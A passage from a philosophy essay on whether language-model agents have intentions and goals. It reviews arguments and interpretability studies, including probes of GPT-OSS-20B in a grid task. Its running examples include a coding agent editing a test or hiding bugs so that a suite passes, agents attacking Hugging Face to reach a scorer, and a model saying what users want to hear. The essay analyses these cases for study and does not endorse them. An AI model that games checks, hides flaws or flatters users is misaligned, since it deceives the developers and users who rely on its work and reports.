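2. Such an agent needs states that are meaningful to the agent itself, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. A language model's states are like this, and the model neither endorses nor disowns what it writes.
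4. Language models are therefore not morally responsible.

Keshet argues that randomness can't give a model intentions of its own, because an unpredictable output has no more of an author than a predictable one. The same applies to models that write out their reasoning before answering, since they generate that reasoning the same way they generate other text and choose between candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an external score.

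Keshet is right that randomness doesn't create commitment, but an agent can still commit to an option picked at random. Someone choosing between two equally good repairs can toss a coin and then stick to the result. Once the software has drawn a token, that token becomes part of the model's input and affects everything that follows. After "His hunger was like a starving", few endings other than "rabbit" make sense. Whether an agent is committed in Bratman's sense depends on what it does after the draw, such as whether it keeps to the repair it has started.

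Keshet also argues from how models learn, saying that training uses no sampling and teaches a model only to continue human text. This describes the first stage of training, but in reinforcement learning the model samples its own outputs and developers reward some of them.

Keshet's main disagreement with Williams is about what could count as evidence. Keshet objects to the functionalist definition of mental states by their causal roles, arguing that the right causal organisation wouldn't make a state meaningful to the system. If Keshet is right, no experiment with features or vectors could show that a model has intentions. We could still use the experiments to find out whether the model has states that determine what it does and guide its later planning, which is most of what an observer needs to know to predict its behaviour.

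### A model finding its way through a grid

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural and internal evidence to study GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They gave it a text version of a square grid showing the walls, its position and a goal square, and had it move one step at a time. Because the agent could see the whole grid, it didn't have to explore or remember anything, and the researchers could calculate the best steps exactly.

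The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from open spaces to dense mazes. On the smallest grids, 97% of the agent's steps were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on grids without walls, but only 67% of its steps were optimal in the densest mazes. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against explanations like the one for CoinRun, where the agents had learned to run to the right.

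The researchers then added a locked door and a key. The agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 of 100 runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal steps took it towards the key. In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in matching grids without a key.

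Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the detours could be a habit triggered by seeing a key. Alternatively, the agent may have wanted the key in case it proved useful later, which would make the key an instrumental goal based on a mistake. One could test this by telling the agent that the key opens nothing. If it understood and kept collecting keys at the same rate, habit would be the better explanation. The version with two routes is less informative, because taking the key there required no extra steps.

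To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes, which are small separate programs that read information from a model's activations. One probe classified each square of the grid as wall, open space, agent or goal. It was correct about 70% of the time when it used activations from just before the model began its written reasoning. The goal position it predicted was less than two steps from the true one on average, even on the largest grids. It identified walls less reliably.

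The researchers used this decoded map to separate mistakes about the grid from a lack of interest in the goal. An agent that is wrong about the goal's location may step in the wrong direction while still trying to get there. On average, 58% of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the decoded map. This is some evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal with an imprecise idea of its surroundings. But a mistaken step can go in at most three directions, so some of the matches must be due to chance. Overall, the agent's steps fitted the real grid better (about 87%) than the decoded map (82.5%).

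### Before and after reasoning

The decoded map's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60% once the model had finished reasoning and was about to move. Another probe predicted the agent's next ten steps all at once. It got the first step right 41.5% of the time with activations from before the reasoning and 66.5% with activations from afterwards. The later activations were also better for predicting the first two, three or four steps. The earlier activations were better for five steps or more, but even with those, the probe got all of the first five right in only 7.3% of cases.

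Random guessing would get five steps right about 0.1% of the time, but a probe could beat that without finding a plan. Agents crossing a grid often take several steps in the same direction, so the probe would only need to read the goal's rough direction. Arghal and colleagues designed their probe so that it couldn't use its own earlier predictions, which makes it less likely that the probe was doing the planning itself.

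As the model reasons, then, information about its next step becomes easier to read, while information about its surroundings and later steps becomes harder to read. An investigator trying to distinguish a selected action from an expected result therefore has to consider when to probe. Just before the coding agent issues its edit, a probe might find much information about changing a 2 to a 3 and little about the test suite passing. We couldn't conclude from this that the agent expected no particular result. It may have used information about the result earlier to choose the edit, and it may not need to keep that information in its latest activations because its written reasoning is still in its input.

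The earlier activations don't show that the agent *intended* to reach the goal, either. The prompt gives the goal's position, and the model could represent it just as it represents a wall, without intending to go there. Researchers would need to show that the representation guides the agent's steps. Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to show this by copying in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the agent's choices only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the tokens the probes had used had no effect. The rhyming experiment is better evidence that a representation guides what the model does, because suppressing one feature changed how the line ended.

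### Asking a model what it meant to write

If the coding agent says it meant to make the test suite pass, it may be reporting an earlier state or just giving a plausible reading of its own transcript. Anthropic's 2025 study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tried to distinguish these possibilities by adding the representation of a known concept to a model's activations and checking whether this changed what the model reported about itself. The models could sometimes detect and name the added concept. They also had some ability to recall earlier internal representations and tell them apart from the text they had read.

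In one experiment on intention, the researchers put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When the researchers also added a representation of the word to the model's activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended.

The transcript was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations. This partly answers the worry that a model's explanations have nothing to do with how it came to act. But the model was wrong, because the researchers had written the word. It apparently treated having the concept in mind beforehand as a sign that it had intended the output. That would be a poor test for the coding agent, because an agent that only foresaw the hidden bug would also have had it in mind before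 the edit.

### From representing the world to wanting something

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. They go through the conditions philosophers have placed on representation, which require internal states to carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support sensible reasoning, share a structure with what they represent, and result from some process of selection, such as training.

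Their main example is a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. A probe could predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. The model had done more than memorize its training games. When the researchers left out of the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the model played those games just as well as the others.

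A model can represent a game board without wanting to win. Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they leave open whether language models have such dispositions. They find coding agents striking because these divide a task into smaller goals, write a plan, follow it and try again when it fails. They expect the question to be easier to settle for representationalists than for interpretationists, since researchers have complete access to a model's internal states but much less evidence about its behaviour than about people's.

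Friedman and Duede think that complete access is less useful than it sounds. Borrowing an analogy from neuroscience, they say that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, and that we have to see birds fly before we can ask what feathers contribute. Researchers who use probes also tend to find the concepts they look for. In the Othello model, probing for whether a square is black or white gives very different results from probing for whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is.

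Friedman and Duede's argument about belief applies equally well to goals. People sometimes *accept* a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. Both states affect what someone says and does, and finding with a probe that a claim is represented as true doesn't show which state is present. To distinguish them, we have to change what is at stake and see whether the person still relies on the claim. Similarly, a coding agent might represent a passing test suite as its own goal or only as what the developer wants. Friedman and Duede suggest varying a model's training and standing instructions, its prompts, its tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

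This is good advice, but behavioural evidence has limits that internal evidence can help overcome. For example, no behaviour could rule out an anti-rational agent that wants the suite to fail. Friedman and Duede accept that internal evidence has a role, but doubt that it will be the largest one.

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue, without first requiring evidence from inside the models, that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. Friedman and Duede report that Cappelen and Dever list eight marks of desire, and that a system needs enough of them but not all. For example, a system that desires something is typically disposed to do what it believes will achieve it, and tends to pay attention to information about it. A coding agent that works towards a passing test suite and checks each test report plausibly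 has both marks. Other marks, such as taking pleasure in getting what one wants, are much harder to establish for software, so whether the agent has a desire depends on how many marks are enough.

Cappelen and Dever say that people soon lose the impression of talking to an agent when they use ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but not when they use a modern model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that modern models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. They are right that the impression proves little. The argument from what models do is less vulnerable because we can test it by guaranteeing the expected result or removing its value, and seeing whether the model still chooses the same action.

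Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject Cappelen and Dever's starting point. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. If they're right, a model that prints "You could edit the test" hasn't made a suggestion. But if we need to know whether a model has intentions before we can say whether it makes suggestions, neither side can use the model's words alone to show whether it has them. A coding agent's edit is better evidence, because it changes the file whether or not the agent's words mean anything.

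### Goals that come from people

A common objection is that a language-model agent has only the goals its users give it. Goldstein and Levinstein raise a version of this objection. An agent that wants a test suite to pass because its prompt asked for that seems to depend on the user for its desires.

Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that the goals of AI systems in general depend on human goals. Popa describes a program that monitors people's mental health. It can learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance, and it may overestimate the risk of self-harm to be on the safe side. But its designers chose the aim of getting people to seek help, and any goals the program sets for itself are sub-goals of the designers' goals. Animals, by contrast, have survival and reproduction as their own goals, even if they can't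 represent them. Popa accepts that such programs are agents in a minimal sense and can pursue goals, but concludes that people are responsible for what the programs do.

A goal can come from someone else and still belong to the agent. A plumber who mends a tap because a customer asked still intends to mend it, and will look for another washer if the first doesn't fit. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, a goal can depend on somebody's request. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know whether it has taken on the goal, so that it will work out how to achieve it and respond to obstacles.

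Agents also sometimes pursue results that nobody asked for. Editing the test isn't a sub-goal of producing working software, because it makes the software less likely to work. No one wanted the CoinRun agents to run past the coin. Popa can reply that people set up the training that led to this behaviour, and this is a good reason to hold them responsible. But we still can't work out what an agent is aiming at just from what its designers wanted.

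### Memory, instability and role-play

Many agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they can't build up lasting beliefs and goals as people do. This limits how far ahead they can plan, unless they leave notes for a later session. But it doesn't rule out short-term intentions, since even a person with severe amnesia can intend to make a cup of tea and put the kettle on. In defending the idea that models have beliefs, Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that a model can learn from what it reads during a session, and that people forget things too.

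Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its actions as different means to a single goal. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training produces only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. An agent's behaviour may then reflect a mixture of its training, its standing instructions and the user's request, with no set priority among them.

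One of their two replies is that each session involves a different agent. If you ask a model for a poem today and a game of chess tomorrow, the agent in the chess session has the goal of beating you and no goal involving poetry. This reply works well for different tasks, but less well if two wordings of the *same* task lead to different goals, since we would then have to watch each session for a while before we could predict anything. An investigator could check how stable a session is by rewording the task halfway through. If the agent continues towards the same result, its goal doesn't depend on the exact wording.

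Their other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the different answers. A model might contradict itself because it says what people want to hear rather than what it believes. This is possible, but almost any answer might please someone. To test the claim, we would need cases where the agent could please the user only by doing the task badly.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest treating what a model says as role-play. Training on human writing teaches a model to continue text as a particular kind of writer would, so it may be playing a helpful assistant or a ruthless trader. The model need not have the character's intentions, just as an actor who plays a murderer doesn't intend to kill anyone. Freire and colleagues find this useful for describing conversations without assuming a self behind the words.

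The comparison with acting works better for conversation than for agents with tools, because a coding agent's commands change real files. If an actor knowingly put real poison in another actor's glass, being in character wouldn't excuse him. His actions would still be directed at a result, whatever had led him to pursue it. Actors also have intentions of their own, such as giving a good performance. If the model has an intention of that kind, role-play doesn't show that it lacks intentions. If it doesn't, it isn't playing a role in the ordinary sense, and we still have to explain why its actions fit together.

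Whether an agent is role-playing can change what we predict it will do. If a coding agent hides bugs because its instructions cast it as a careless contractor, it should stop when new instructions cast it as a safety inspector. An agent that wants to hide bugs for some other reason might play the inspector and keep hiding them.

### The model, the session or the character

These replies attribute goals to different things. The *model* is the trained network, which may run in thousands of places at once. A *session* is one continuous run with its own instructions and history. The *character* is whoever the model is writing as, such as the careless contractor. Goldstein and Levinstein think questions about representation mainly concern the model, and those about action mainly the chatbot built on it. If so, the thing that represents the world and the thing that has goals may not be quite the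 same.

We can turn this into a question about what makes a goal persist. Suppose we find that a coding agent regularly hides bugs.

| Where the goal belongs | When the agent should go on hiding bugs | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | In new sessions and when it plays other characters | Further training |
| The session | After a change of character in the same session | A fresh start without the same history |
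| The character | Wherever the model plays the same character | A change of character |

The experiments point to different answers for different behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B headed for the goal square because it was instructed to in its prompt, so that goal is best ascribed to the session. It was never instructed to collect useless keys, but it was drawn to them in many separate runs, so that tendency seems to belong to the model, whether or not it amounts to a goal. In the experiment by Menon and colleagues, newer models kept an older model's environmental shares, so the influence of the old goal had passed from one model to another.

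The motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to attribute. The agents may have shared an interest in the scorer because the model had acquired that interest in training, or because they all faced tasks that seemed to have no legitimate solution. Running the same model on tasks it could solve honestly would help distinguish these explanations. If it still looked for the scorer, new instructions or a fresh session would probably not stop it, and its developers would have to change the training.
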